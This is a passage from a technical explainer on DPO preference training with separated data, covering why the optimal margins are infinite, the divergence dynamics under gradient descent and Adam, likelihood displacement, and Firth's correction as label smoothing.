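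If 80% of a large group of annotators prefer the first response, the best margin is log 4 = 1.39. Dividing by β gives a gap of 13.9 at β = 0.1 and 2.8 at β = 0.5, so a larger β keeps the gap smaller, as intended. If the labels are unanimous, the best margin is infinite, and so is the gap at either β. Fisch and colleagues say that β can limit the speed of the divergence but "cannot alter the final destination". *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (Nath, Jung and colleagues, 2024) also describes the degeneracy as independent of β.

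Trained models fit this account. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train a translation model with 7 billion parameters at three values of β, then measured the margins on held-out clear preferences. The average margin was 8.2 at β = 0.1, 9.5 at β = 0.5 and 10.0 at β = 1. The tenfold increase in β raised the margin by only about a fifth, so the average gap, which is the margin divided by β, fell from 82 to 10. Training stopped at a finite point in each run, where β does affect how far the policy has moved.

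Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback is less affected by the same data, even though its reward model uses the same logistic loss and unanimous labels make the optimal rewards infinite there too. Azar and colleagues argue that in practice the reward model underfits, partly because developers regularize it, so its rewards stay finite. The KL penalty in the second stage can then limit how far the policy moves. DPO lacks this protection because it trains no separate reward model.

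### Conflicting labels and cycles

The most direct way to prevent separation on a pair is to record conflicting labels for it. If three annotators prefer the first response and one prefers the second, the best margin is log 3 ≈ 1.1, which is a log-ratio gap of 11 at β = 0.1. But if the dataset's developers reduce the four labels to one by majority vote before training, the best margin is infinite.

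Conflicts are common when researchers collect more than one label per pair. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons, a figure uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way because the sample is small. The table above shows that two independent labels would also agree 68% of the time if the true preference were 0.8. Since participants sometimes contradicted their own earlier labels, disagreement between people is not the only source of conflict.

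MultiPref is a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each labeled by two crowdworkers and two experts. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too on only 2,885 comparisons, or 27.6%. If each annotator independently preferred the same response with probability 0.8 and there were no ties, this would happen on about 46% of comparisons. At least 72% of the comparisons therefore contain some disagreement, but not all of it is between opposite preferences, because annotators could also choose a tie.

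Few datasets preserve such conflicts. *Whose Gold?* notes that PRISM, another preference dataset, assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people rate the same item, and that HelpSteer2 publishes only aggregated scores. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) cites human agreement of 59–68% for UltraFeedback, but the training data contains only one label per pair, so it doesn't show the disagreement.

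Cycles within a prompt also prevent separation. If annotators prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, the three margins sum to zero, because each is a difference between two scores, so they cannot all be positive. With one label for each comparison, the best fit gives all three responses the same score and every comparison a probability of 0.5. Wills and colleagues show that this restriction applies to any model that scores responses separately, however large it is. A cycle requires at least three comparisons on the same prompt, so it cannot occur in a dataset with one pair per prompt.

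### Ties

A tie has the same effect as a contradiction if one counts it as half a win for each response. The loss is then

½ log(1 + exp(−m)) + ½ log(1 + exp(m)),

with its minimum at m = 0. Butler and Whelan remark that half-wins violate the binomial assumption behind the model but can work well for estimating strengths. In the one-pair example, adding one tie to n unanimous labels gives the first response n + ½ wins and the second ½, so the best margin is log(2n + 1). This is 1.1 for n = 1 and 3.0 for n = 10.

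Nath and colleagues found equal scores in about 17% of UltraFeedback pairs, but developers usually discard such ties. According to Chen and colleagues, the Llama 3 team trained only on pairs in which the chosen response was clearly better, and the Qwen2 team used a reward model to select the best and worst of several responses.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of keeping near-ties in the preference data. For each Chinese sentence, they generated 32 translations with their model and scored them with an automatic metric. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, giving about 16,000 pairs of each kind. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO at β = 0.1 reduced the average margin on held-out clear pairs from 8.2 to 2.4. The policy also stayed closer to the reference, but the translations got worse.

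The preference data in this experiment were still formally separated. Chen and colleagues labelled the slightly better translation in each tied pair as the winner, so every label agreed with the metric's scores, and free scores could fit them all. During training, however, the model hardly increased its margins on the tied pairs. The smaller margins reflect how hard these pairs are to tell apart in a limited amount of training, not the existence of a finite optimum.

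The two alternative losses in the same paper assign ties their own probability. The loss on a tied pair is smallest at m = 0 and rises in both directions, while the loss on a clear pair keeps falling as m grows, without reaching a minimum. With disjoint pairs and free parameters, the margins of tied pairs would therefore stay at zero while those of clear pairs diverged. In the experiment, where all pairs shared one model, the two losses gave average margins of 2.9 and 4.6 on clear pairs at β = 0.1, without the drop in translation quality.

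Selecting clear preferences thus removes labels that could keep the estimates finite, but it can also improve the trained model. *When Data is the Algorithm* reports that removing pairs whose labels disagreed with a reward model improved results on almost all benchmarks for both Llama and Qwen models.

### Small models

With few enough parameters, ordinary label noise prevents separation even if no pair appears twice. Because the pairs must then share coefficients, changing a coefficient to improve the fit on one pair worsens it on another. Even a pair with unanimous labels therefore gets a finite margin.

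A linear reward model with 4,096 features, trained on the 63,967 UltraFeedback pairs, has 0.064 parameters per observation. If the features were normally distributed, Candès and Sur's formula would predict separation at this ratio only if the true coefficients predicted at least about 96% of the labels correctly. Human annotators agree with each other far less often than that, so estimates from human labels should be finite. Training all the weights of a language model on the same pairs involves more than a million times as many parameters, and label noise no longer prevents separation.

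## What happens to the log-ratios and the policy during training on separated data?

On separated data, the optimal log-ratio gaps are infinite, so no training run reaches them. The policy a run produces depends on how fast the gaps grow before training stops and on which responses gain or lose probability during training.

### The speed on a single pair

Gradient flow is gradient descent with very small steps, and the training time t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. In the linear approximation described earlier, the margin of a single pair is m = Φ·Δθ, where Δθ is the change in the parameters and Φ is the pair's predictor, or gradient feature. The loss has slope −σ(−m) in m, so the parameters move along Φ at speed σ(−m), and

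dm/dt = kσ(−m) = k / (1 + exp(m)),

where k is the squared length of Φ. Multiplying both sides by 1 + exp(m) and integrating from m = 0 at t = 0 gives

m + exp(m) = kt + 1.

The margin m initially grows at a rate of k/2. Soon exp(m) is much larger than m, and from then on m is close to log(kt).

| kt | Margin m | Gap h at β = 0.1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 4.4 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 21.8 | 0.11 |
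| 100 | 4.57 | 45.7 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 69.0 | 0.0010 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 92.1 | 0.0001 |

Ten times more training adds log 10, or about 2.3, to the margin. This is slow compared with Newton's method, which adds 1 per iteration. But at β = 0.1, the tenfold increase in training adds about 23 to the gap, which multiplies the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one by ten billion.

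If n annotators all prefer the same response in the pair and the loss sums over their labels, nk replaces k. Ten unanimous labels therefore have the same effect as ten times the training on one label.

Because Φ contains a factor β, k is proportional to β². Raising β from 0.1 to 1 multiplies k by 100, which adds about 4.6 to the margin late in training. A run that reaches a margin of 4.57 and a gap of 45.7 at β = 0.1 would reach a margin and a gap of 9.21 at β = 1. Chen and colleagues found that the same change in β raised the average margin by only 1.8 in their translation experiment, but they measured held-out pairs in a network where all pairs share parameters.

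### Many pairs and the maximum-margin direction

With many pairs, the direction in which the parameters diverge also matters. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on completely separated data, with a small enough fixed step and any starting point, behaves as

b(t) = b̂ log t + remainder,

where b̂ is the shortest vector that gives every observation a margin of at least 1. The remainder stays bounded for almost every data set and otherwise grows no faster than log log t. The length of b therefore grows like log t, while its direction tends to that of b̂. This is the maximum-margin direction, the one in which the smallest margin is largest for a given length of b. Support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, compute it explicitly.

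Gradient descent finds this direction because the loss has an exponential tail. An observation with a large margin m_i has a weight of about exp(−m_i) in the gradient, so adding 5 to its margin reduces its weight by a factor of about 150. Late in training, almost all of the gradient comes from the observations with the smallest margins, called the support vectors, and the parameters move in a direction that increases those margins.

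Suppose two pairs have perpendicular gradient features with lengths 1 and 0.1. The pairs do not affect each other, so the single-pair formula applies to each, with k = 1 and k = 0.01. At t = 10,000 the margins are 9.2 and 4.6, and at t = 1,000,000 they are 13.8 and 9.2. The difference settles at log 100 = 4.6 while both margins keep growing, so their ratio tends to 1, as in the maximum-margin solution, but at t = 1,000,000 it is still 1.5. In general, the loss falls like 1/t, while the error in the direction shrinks only like 1/log t.

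### Gradient weights in DPO

Sasaki and Sato apply this theorem to the linearized form of DPO. They assume that the pairs are completely separated. It follows that under gradient flow the update converges in direction to the maximum-margin solution for the gradient features. The update itself is

Δθ = A₁Φ₁ + … + A_nΦ_n,

where A_i is the total over training of σ(−m_i), the weight of pair i in the gradient. All the weights start at one half, so at first the top 10% of pairs hold about 10% of the total. If the theory is right, the total should concentrate on the support pairs. In the two-pair example, A_i equals m_i/k_i, so by t = 10,000 the pair with the short gradient feature holds 98% of it.

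Sasaki and Sato measured this concentration on 1,000 pairs. In GPT-2 Small, the share of the top 10% rose from 10.9% after one epoch (one pass through the data) to 28.8% after 100 and 39.6% after 1,000. The share rose much faster in larger models. In Llama-3-8B, it went from 11.8% to 41.8% and then 52.5% in three epochs, and in Mistral-7B it reached 43.8% in the same time.

Concentration alone does not prove that the data are separated. In the six-point example with two swapped labels, where the estimate is finite, the two swapped points are a third of the data but have 70% of the gradient weight at the optimum. Unlike on separated data, every A_i keeps growing in proportion to training time when the data overlap. In a smaller run on 100 pairs, Sasaki and Sato saw most of the weights stop growing while a few became large, which fits separation better than overlap.

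They also derive an upper bound on the number of support pairs, equal to the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products Φ_i·Φ_j divided by the square of the maximum margin γ. For the 100 pairs, they report bounds of 14 and 11. These figures cannot be correct, so the measured weights are better evidence of the number of support pairs. On separated data, the bound is always at least the number of pairs n. The unit vector in the maximum-margin direction has an inner product of at least γ with every Φ_i, so the sum of the features has a length of at least nγ, and the largest eigenvalue is at least (nγ)²/n = nγ².

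The gap also grew without levelling off. In GPT-2 Medium, the average difference in log-probability between preferred and rejected responses was 11.7 after one epoch, 54.0 after 100 and 128.6 after 1,000. The last tenfold increase in training added about 75, whereas the single-pair formula gives 23 at β = 0.1. The gap can grow faster than the formula predicts for pairs that are not support pairs, or for all pairs under a different optimizer. Sasaki and Sato report neither β nor the optimizer, so their figures don't show which explanation is right.

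The support pairs are the hardest to fit together with the rest. It seems likely that many of them are mislabelled, though Sasaki and Sato did not test this. If they are, long training mostly fits wrong labels.

### Faster growth under Adam

Developers usually train language models with Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides each parameter's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. Under plain gradient descent, the margin's growth slows because the gradient shrinks. Adam largely cancels this slowdown because its divisor shrinks too.

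For a single pair and a small learning rate, every parameter moves by nearly the learning rate at each step, so the margin grows in almost a straight line. If the margin starts out growing by 0.0001 per step under both optimizers, and Adam has its common settings, the margins are approximately:

| Steps | Gradient flow | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 100,000 | 2.9 | 9.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 | 91 |

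With a larger learning rate, the gradient shrinks faster than the divisor can. The constant β₂ (unrelated to DPO's β) sets how slowly old gradients lose weight in Adam's average of squared gradients. At the common setting of 0.999, the divisor shrinks by at most 0.05% per step, so in the long run the margin cannot grow by more than about 1 every 2,000 steps, however large the learning rate.

*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) covers logistic regression trained with full-batch Adam and a learning rate that shrinks towards zero. Zhang, Zou and Cao proved that the loss eventually falls at least exponentially in the sum of the learning rates. With a learning rate proportional to 1/√t, that sum grows like √t, so training for ten times as many steps multiplies the guaranteed margin by about 3.2.

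*Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) shows, for a continuous-time version of Adam, that the margin of a linear model grows in proportion to the number of steps when the learning rate is constant. In certain deeper networks, the smallest margin eventually grows by half of −log β₂ per step, regardless of the learning rate. At the common setting of β₂, it would again rise by 1 every 2,000 steps. Three-layer networks trained on 1,024 images of digits closely matched the predicted rate. The theory covers only homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. Transformers, the networks behind language models, are not generally homogeneous.

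Adam also changes the direction. Zhang and colleagues proved that it tends to the direction with the largest margin relative to the largest single coefficient, instead of relative to the ordinary length. But when Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data*, trained on ten random points in 50 dimensions, Adam with one observation per step ended up in a different direction, closer to the one that gradient descent finds. They also proved that, for some specially constructed data sets, this version of Adam converges to exactly the gradient descent direction. Since DPO runs use small batches, the limiting direction for a language model is uncertain.

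All these proofs leave out a small constant, typically 10⁻⁸, that programs add to Adam's divisor to avoid dividing by zero. Once the gradients are much smaller than this constant, Adam behaves like gradient descent and growth becomes logarithmic again. In Gronich and Vardi's experiments, the constant made little difference for most of training.

### What early stopping does

Stopping training after a fixed number of steps keeps every gap finite. A learning rate that falls to zero has much the same effect, because the sum of the learning rates limits how far the parameters can move. Most DPO runs last only a few epochs, so they are in effect stopped early, even if no one intended this as a remedy.

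Early stopping is a poor remedy because the resulting margins don't reliably reflect how much evidence the labels provide. In the one-pair example, the margin at the stopping time is close to log(nkt), so a pair with a longer gradient feature gets a larger margin from the same labels. If training on the two perpendicular pairs, which have one label each, stops at t = 100, one pair has a margin of 4.57 and a modelled preference of 99%, while the other has a margin of 0.44 and a modelled preference of 61%.

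The validation loss (the loss on held-out data) can also be a poor guide to when to stop training. Soudry and colleagues prove that if the limiting direction misclassifies even one held-out observation, this loss eventually grows at least like log t, though accuracy may still improve. When they trained an image classifier, the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 between epochs 50 and 4,000, while the error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They conclude that one should watch the error rate, since the rising loss only reflects larger parameters.

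This advice does not carry over to DPO. A classifier's decision depends only on the sign of its output, so scaling up its parameters does not change its decisions. In DPO, the margin is β times a change in the log-probabilities of text, and the model generates text by sampling from those probabilities, so two runs can rank every held-out pair identically and still produce very different text.

Stopping early may reduce accuracy only a little. *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026) shows that the parameters of a linear classifier trained with an exponential loss turn towards the maximum-margin direction early, while their length keeps growing slowly. But the guarantee is weak. If the features have a length of at most 1 and the maximum margin is 0.25, it only ensures that the parameters get within roughly 60 degrees of that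 direction early on. Getting much closer can take a very long time.

### Where the linear approximation fails

The linear approximation is weakest when the parameters diverge, and Sasaki and Sato acknowledge that it may not hold throughout a large model's training.

The linear approximation must eventually fail, because it lets a response's log-probability rise without limit, while a real log-probability cannot exceed zero. If the reference policy gives the preferred response a log-probability of −45, as in the earlier example, that response's log-ratio cannot exceed +45. A gap of 69, which the single-pair formula gives at kt = 1,000 and β = 0.1, then requires the rejected response to have a log-ratio of −24 or lower. Once the preferred response's log-ratio reaches its limit, the gap can grow only if the rejected response's log-ratio falls.

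Fisch and colleagues prove divergence for disjoint pairs using an exact model with one parameter per response, so the divergence does not depend on linearization. The linear approximation matters for its speed and direction.

### Why both responses can lose probability

The DPO loss depends only on the gap, so it does not determine the probability of either response. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, of which only the first two appear in the training data. All the policies below except the reference have the same gap, log 1,000 = 6.9, and so the same loss at β = 0.1.

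| Policy | Preferred | Rejected | Not in the data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.69 |
| First | 0.9 | 0.0009 | 0.0991 | 0.41 |
| Second | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.998999 | 0.41 |

In the limit of infinite gaps, the rejected responses have zero probability, and the preferred ones only need a probability above zero. Fisch and colleagues prove (Corollary 1) that every such policy minimizes the DPO loss when the pairs are disjoint and each response has its own parameter. A policy can therefore be optimal even if it almost never produces any response from the training data, preferred or rejected.

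Training may not reach such a policy. With a single pair and one free parameter per response, gradient descent raises the preferred response's parameter, lowers the rejected one's by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged. The preferred response then always gains probability. It can lose probability on a single pair only if the responses share parameters.

Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. Under gradient flow on one pair,

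d log π(y⁺|x)/dt = βσ(−m)(g⁺·g⁺ − g⁺·g⁻).

This holds exactly for any network, with the gradients taken at the current parameters. The preferred response loses probability whenever g⁺·g⁻ is larger than g⁺·g⁺, which requires the gradients to point in similar directions and g⁻ to be longer than g⁺. The step that lowers the probability of the rejected response then also lowers that of the preferred one, but the gap still widens because the rejected one falls faster.

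Sasaki and Sato recorded this in GPT-2 Medium. From epoch 1 to epoch 1,000, the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell from −247 to −308, and that of the rejected responses fell from −259 to −437. A typical preferred response became about 10²⁶ times less probable, even though its margin over the rejected response grew.

### Where the probability goes

Fisch and colleagues analyze a case where the lost probability can be tracked exactly. Their bag-of-words model draws each token independently, with one parameter per token. Suppose the vocabulary has five tokens, all equally likely at first. The preferred response is "yes it is good" and the rejected one is "yes it is bad". The three shared tokens cancel in the gradient, so training changes only two parameters, raising the one for "good" and lowering the one for "bad".

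| Gap h | yes it is good | yes it is bad | good good good good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| 2 | 0.0020 | 0.00027 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.00060 | 0.000011 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 0.000070 | 0.0000002 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.0000003 | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.92 |

The preferred response's probability rises slightly at first and then collapses, while nearly all the probability moves to a text that repeats the distinguishing token. Fisch and colleagues prove more generally that an upper bound on the preferred response's probability falls throughout training whenever the two responses differ in more than one token count, and that the text repeating the most distinctive token becomes more probable relative to the preferred response. The decline is steepest when the two responses are nearly the same. Stopping training early enough to protect similar pairs therefore leaves more distinct pairs underfitted.

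The model exaggerates the danger because it cannot use context. A real language model can learn to write "good" only after "yes it is", which would raise the probability of the preferred response. But similarity does seem to matter. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where preferred responses lose probability, which it calls likelihood displacement. In one of its examples, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" makes "Yes" more likely. Fisch and colleagues cite the paper's findings as related to their own work.

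A second mechanism comes from the softmax function, which turns a score for each token (a logit) into probabilities. A gradient step that makes token j less likely lowers its logit by η(1 − p_j), where η is the step size, and raises the logit of every other token i by ηp_i, so the most probable of these other tokens rises most. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, and a step with η = 2 makes the last one less likely. The new probabilities are 0.94, 0.048, 0.010 and 0.0003. The second and third tokens lose most of their probability even though the step raised their logits.

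*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) calls this the squeezing effect. It is strongest when the rejected token is already improbable, because that token has almost no probability left to lose. If the preferred and rejected tokens follow the same text, the extra terms in the two updates cancel. After the responses diverge, the model predicts their tokens from different preceding text, so the terms no longer cancel. Shared parameters can then spread the effect to the preferred response.

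Separation makes the squeezing last longer, because training keeps pushing down rejected responses that are already extremely unlikely.

### The gap and the level

Separation explains why the gap has no finite optimum, but not why the level of the two probabilities is free, since the level is just as free when the data overlap. For example, with labels split three to one and β = 0.1, the best gap is about 11, so the odds between the two responses should shift by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049. If the reference policy gives the responses equal probabilities, then probabilities of 0.9 and 0.000015 produce this shift, and so do 0.001 and 0.000000017.

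Fixing the level does not bound the gap either. Adding a term −λ log π(y⁺|x) to the loss, with λ positive, favors policies that make the preferred response likely. With one unanimous pair and free probabilities, the total loss is then smallest when the preferred response has probability 1 and the rejected one has probability 0. This determines the level, but the gap is still infinite.

The two problems interact, because the level can fall further as the gap grows. In the bag-of-words example, each additional unit of gap eventually lowers the preferred response's log-probability by 1.5. If the labels are unanimous, this decline never stops. If they are split three to one and β = 0.1, it stops at a gap of 11, but by then the preferred response's probability has dropped from 0.0016 to about 0.00000007. With the same split and β = 0.5, the gap stops growing at 2.2, and the preferred response's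 probability ends at 0.0019, slightly above where it started.

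## What does Firth's correction do, and can it be used on a language model?

Unlike early stopping, the statistical remedies change the loss so that it has a minimum at a finite margin. Statisticians often recommend Firth's correction for separated data, but David Firth originally introduced it in 1993, in *Bias reduction of maximum likelihood estimates*, to remove a systematic error that also affects finite estimates.

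### The bias of maximum likelihood

An estimate is biased if its average over many samples differs from the true value. In the one-pair example, if k of n annotators prefer the first response, the maximum likelihood estimate of the margin is log(k/(n − k)). Suppose 80% of people prefer that response, so the true margin is 1.39. The estimate is 2.20 (0.81 too high) if 90 of 100 annotators prefer it, and 0.85 (0.54 too low) if 70 do. Log-odds change faster as a probability approaches 1, so errors in the two directions don't cancel, and the average estimate is too far from zero.

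Stolte, Herbrandt and Ligges (2024), in *A comprehensive review of bias reduction methods for logistic regression*, write the bias as a series whose terms shrink like 1/n, 1/n² and so on. For a single margin, the first term is

(p − ½) / (np(1 − p)),

where p = σ(m) is the true probability. At p = 0.8 this is about 1.9/n, or 0.019 for 100 annotators. With several predictors, and under some further assumptions, maximum likelihood inflates every coefficient by roughly the number of coefficients divided by n. Twenty coefficients and 200 observations would make the estimates about 10% too large.

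Subtracting this term from the estimate would remove most of the bias, but only if there is a finite estimate to subtract it from. Firth instead changed the equation that defines the estimate. Maximum likelihood solves k − np = 0, where the left side is the slope of the log-likelihood, called the score. The score falls by np(1 − p) for each unit of m, so lowering it by np(1 − p) times the bias moves the solution down by about the right amount. That product is p − ½, and the new equation is

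k − np − (p − ½) = 0, with the solution p = (k + ½)/(n + 1).

The estimated margin is now log((k + ½)/(n − k + ½)). With ten annotators and a true margin of 1.39, its average over all possible samples is 1.375. The maximum likelihood estimate has no finite average, because all ten annotators prefer the first response in 11% of samples.

If the labels are unanimous, then k = n and the estimate is

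m = log(2n + 1),

which is 1.10 for one label, 3.04 for ten and 5.30 for a hundred. This is the same margin that maximum likelihood gives after the addition of one tie. Because the margin is finite, β again controls how far the policy moves: for one label, the gap is 11 at β = 0.1 and 2.2 at β = 0.5.

### The penalty and the leverages

For several coefficients, let p_i = σ(m_i) be the modelled probability of the label that observation i actually has. The Fisher information is the matrix

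I(b) = Σ p_i(1 − p_i) z_i z_iᵀ,

which is also the curvature of the logistic loss. Its determinant is large when the data pin down all the coefficients sharply. Firth showed that in logistic regression his change to the score amounts to minimizing

L(b) − ½ log det I(b).

In Bayesian terms, Firth's correction multiplies the likelihood by the Jeffreys prior, which is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. Jeffreys designed it in 1946 so that it would not depend on the choice of units or coordinates. We therefore get the same m whether we treat the margin or the log-ratio gap as the free parameter.

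Setting the slope of the penalized loss to zero gives the modified score equation,

Σ [(1 − p_i) + v_i(½ − p_i)] z_i = 0.

Here v_i is the leverage of observation i, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the observation determines its own fitted value. (Statisticians usually write it h_i, but h is the log-ratio gap here.) The leverage v_i equals p_i(1 − p_i) z_iᵀ I(b)⁻¹ z_i, and the leverages sum to the number of coefficients. In the one-pair example, n labels share one coefficient, so each has a leverage of 1/n.

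*Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (Puhr, Heinze and colleagues, 2017) describes the equation as maximum likelihood on an enlarged data set. Each observation gains two artificial copies with the same predictors, one with each label, and each copy has a weight of v_i/2. Because every observation now appears with both labels, the two labels overlap in the enlarged data set. Fitting takes several rounds because the leverages v_i depend on the coefficients.

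In a two-by-two table, this procedure adds half an observation to each cell. In the earlier table with an empty cell, the coefficient becomes log((25.5 × 100.5)/(0.5 × 50.5)) = 4.62. Its standard error is 1.45, compared with a standard error of 1773 in R's uncorrected output. For the six completely separated observations, the corrected coefficient is 0.94 with a standard error of 0.66.

### Why the estimates are always finite

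In *A solution to the problem of separation in logistic regression*, Heinze and Schemper (2002) applied Firth's correction to separated data and found that it produced finite estimates. One of their examples is the endometrial cancer study for which R returned a coefficient of 18.19. The study's data, reproduced in hmclearn's *Endometrial Cancer Dataset*, include three risk factors and a tumour grade (low or high) for each of 79 patients.

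Heinze and Schemper also compared four methods in simulations. According to Stolte and colleagues' summary, Firth's correction had the lowest bias, though it sometimes overcorrected slightly. Exact logistic regression, which avoids large-sample approximations by conditioning on totals in the data, often gave no usable answer because only one outcome was compatible with those totals.

Firth's estimate is finite but still uncertain, and Heinze and Schemper found that the usual interval, the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, often describes that uncertainty badly. They often prefer profile intervals, which contain every value that the penalized likelihood does not clearly rule out. For ten unanimous labels, the usual 95% interval for the margin runs from 0.07 to 6.0, and the profile interval from 1.0 to 7.9. The profile interval extends further above the estimate than below it,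 consistent with the one-sided confidence sets described earlier.

Heinze and Schemper conjectured that the corrected estimates are finite for every data set. Kosmidis and Firth (2018) proved this in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* for any data in which no predictor is a weighted sum of the others. If some coefficients go to infinity, observations whose margins also go to infinity contribute nothing to the information in the limit, because p_i(1 − p_i) goes to zero. The other observations have margins that stay finite, so they carry no information about the direction in which the coefficients are moving. The determinant of the information matrix therefore goes to zero, and the penalty, −½ log det I(b), goes to infinity. Since the logistic loss is never negative, the penalized loss also goes to infinity, so its minimum must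 be at finite coefficients.

The same proof works if any other positive number a replaces the factor of ½. In the one-pair example, the margin is then log((n + a)/a), so the choice of a determines how large the finite margin is. With one label (n = 1), the margin is 1.10 at a = 0.5 and 2.40 at a = 0.1.

Some simulation studies are less favourable to the correction. Stolte and colleagues cite one by Maiti and Pradhan, who found a large bias on separated data sets, and another by Bull, Mak and Greenwood, who found that the average bias was closer to zero with the separated data sets included than without them. The one-pair example is consistent with both results. With ten annotators and a true margin of 1.39, the corrected estimate is 3.04 in samples where everyone prefers the first response and averages 1.17 in the rest. The average over all samples is close to the true margin, but the estimate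 from a separated sample is usually too large.

### The correction as label smoothing

Label smoothing trains a model as if each label were wrong with probability ε. The slope of the smoothed loss for observation i is proportional to (1 − ε) − p_i, so training stops pushing the margin up once p_i reaches 1 − ε. The bracket in Firth's modified score can be rearranged into this form:

(1 − p_i) + v_i(½ − p_i) = (1 + v_i) [(1 − ε_i) − p_i], with ε_i = v_i / (2(1 + v_i)).

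Firth's correction is therefore label smoothing with a separate rate for each observation and a weight of 1 + v_i. More precisely, with the leverages v_i fixed at their final values, the weighted and smoothed loss has its minimum at Firth's estimate. Kosmidis and Firth's adjusted data give the same result, because one version of their adjustment adds v_i/2 to the count of successes and v_i to the total.

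As a check, a leverage of 1/n gives ε = 1/(2(n + 1)), so the smoothed loss is smallest at a margin of log((1 − ε)/ε) = log(2n + 1), as before.

| Unanimous labels | Leverage of each | Smoothing rate ε | Margin m | Gap h at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.10 | 11.0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.045 | 3.04 | 30.4 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0050 | 5.30 | 53.0 |

Ordinary label smoothing uses one fixed rate, so ten unanimous labels lead to the same margin as one. Under Firth's correction, the rate falls as evidence accumulates and differs between observations in the same data set. In the six-point example, the outermost points have a leverage of 0.28 and a smoothing rate of 0.11, and the other four have leverages of about 0.36 and rates of 0.13. The rate can't exceed 0.25 because leverage is at most 1.

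### More parameters than pairs

Kosmidis and Firth's proof requires the data to carry some information about every coefficient. A language model with billions of parameters, trained on tens of thousands of preference pairs, does not meet this condition. The information matrix is a sum of one term per pair, so with n pairs it has at most n nonzero eigenvalues. The rest are zero, so the determinant is zero and the penalty is infinite for every setting of the parameters.

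One can repair the definition by considering only the directions in parameter space that affect the margins, which means replacing the determinant with the product of the nonzero eigenvalues. In the linear approximation to DPO, suppose that the n gradient features are linearly independent. Let K be the matrix of their inner products. The nonzero eigenvalues of the information matrix are then the eigenvalues of an n × n matrix, and their product is

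det K × p₁(1 − p₁) × … × p_n(1 − p_n).

In the linear approximation K is constant, so only the other factors matter. The penalized loss splits into a separate term for each pair,

−log p_i − ½ log(p_i(1 − p_i)) = −1.5 log p_i − 0.5 log(1 − p_i).

This is twice the label-smoothing loss at ε = 0.25. Every leverage is 1, so each pair's loss is smallest at p_i = 0.75, a margin of log 3 = 1.10. At β = 0.1, the log-ratio gap is 11 for every pair. The uncorrected loss would give the same gap if annotators had split three to one on each pair.

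The correction thus gives finite log-ratios, but it loses the property that distinguished it from ordinary smoothing, because the leverages no longer depend on how much evidence the data contain. Suppose two pairs have identical gradient features. They share one direction, so each has leverage ½ and a margin of log 5 = 1.61. If the features differ even slightly, they are linearly independent, so both leverages rise to 1 and both margins fall to 1.10. The correction pools the labels only in the first case, although the two data sets contain practically the same evidence.

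Firth's correction also does not remove the bias. Firth's argument assumes that n is large compared with the number of coefficients, but here each margin is estimated from a single label. If 80% of people prefer the first response in a pair, the estimated margin is 1.10 with probability 80% and −1.10 otherwise. The average estimate is 0.66, less than half the true margin of 1.39.

Ghaffari, Saleh and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Firth Bias Reduction in Few-Shot Classification*, had already derived the reduction to uniform smoothing for classifiers with any number of classes. They trained a new final layer on a fixed image-recognition network, with a few images per class and more features than images. In tests with 16 classes, Firth's penalty raised accuracy by about 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points over an unpenalized classifier, while a penalty on the squared weights made almost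 no difference.

Ghaffari and colleagues attribute the gain to bias reduction, partly because their penalty did better than two variants of label smoothing. With 15 images per class, for instance, it added 1.00 point, while a penalty on confident predictions added 0.57. But they acknowledge that ordinary label smoothing has the same formula as their penalty, so these comparisons cannot separate the effects of bias reduction and smoothing. They also tuned the strength of the penalty on validation data. With 16 classes and one image per independent direction, the exact correction would give the labelled class a probability of only 1/6.

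In a real language model, the gradient features change during training, so K changes too. The exact penalty would also reward parameter settings that make the pairs' gradients longer or less alike, regardless of the labels. Ghaffari and colleagues note that the penalty does not in general equal label smoothing for deep networks, and Kosmidis and Firth's proof covers only models with a linear predictor. Dropping the term in K leaves plain label smoothing at a rate of 0.25, which one can apply directly to DPO.

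### Cost and feasible uses

Computing the exact correction requires the information matrix, which has one row and one column for each parameter. Kosmidis and Firth report that a regression with 1,000 observations and 200 coefficients took 2.7 seconds on a laptop. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the matrix would have 49 billion billion entries. Using K instead is more realistic because 63,967 pairs give about 4 billion entries, but each entry is an inner product of two gradients with 7 billion components. In the linear approximation with independent features, every leverage is 1, so none of this computation is necessary.

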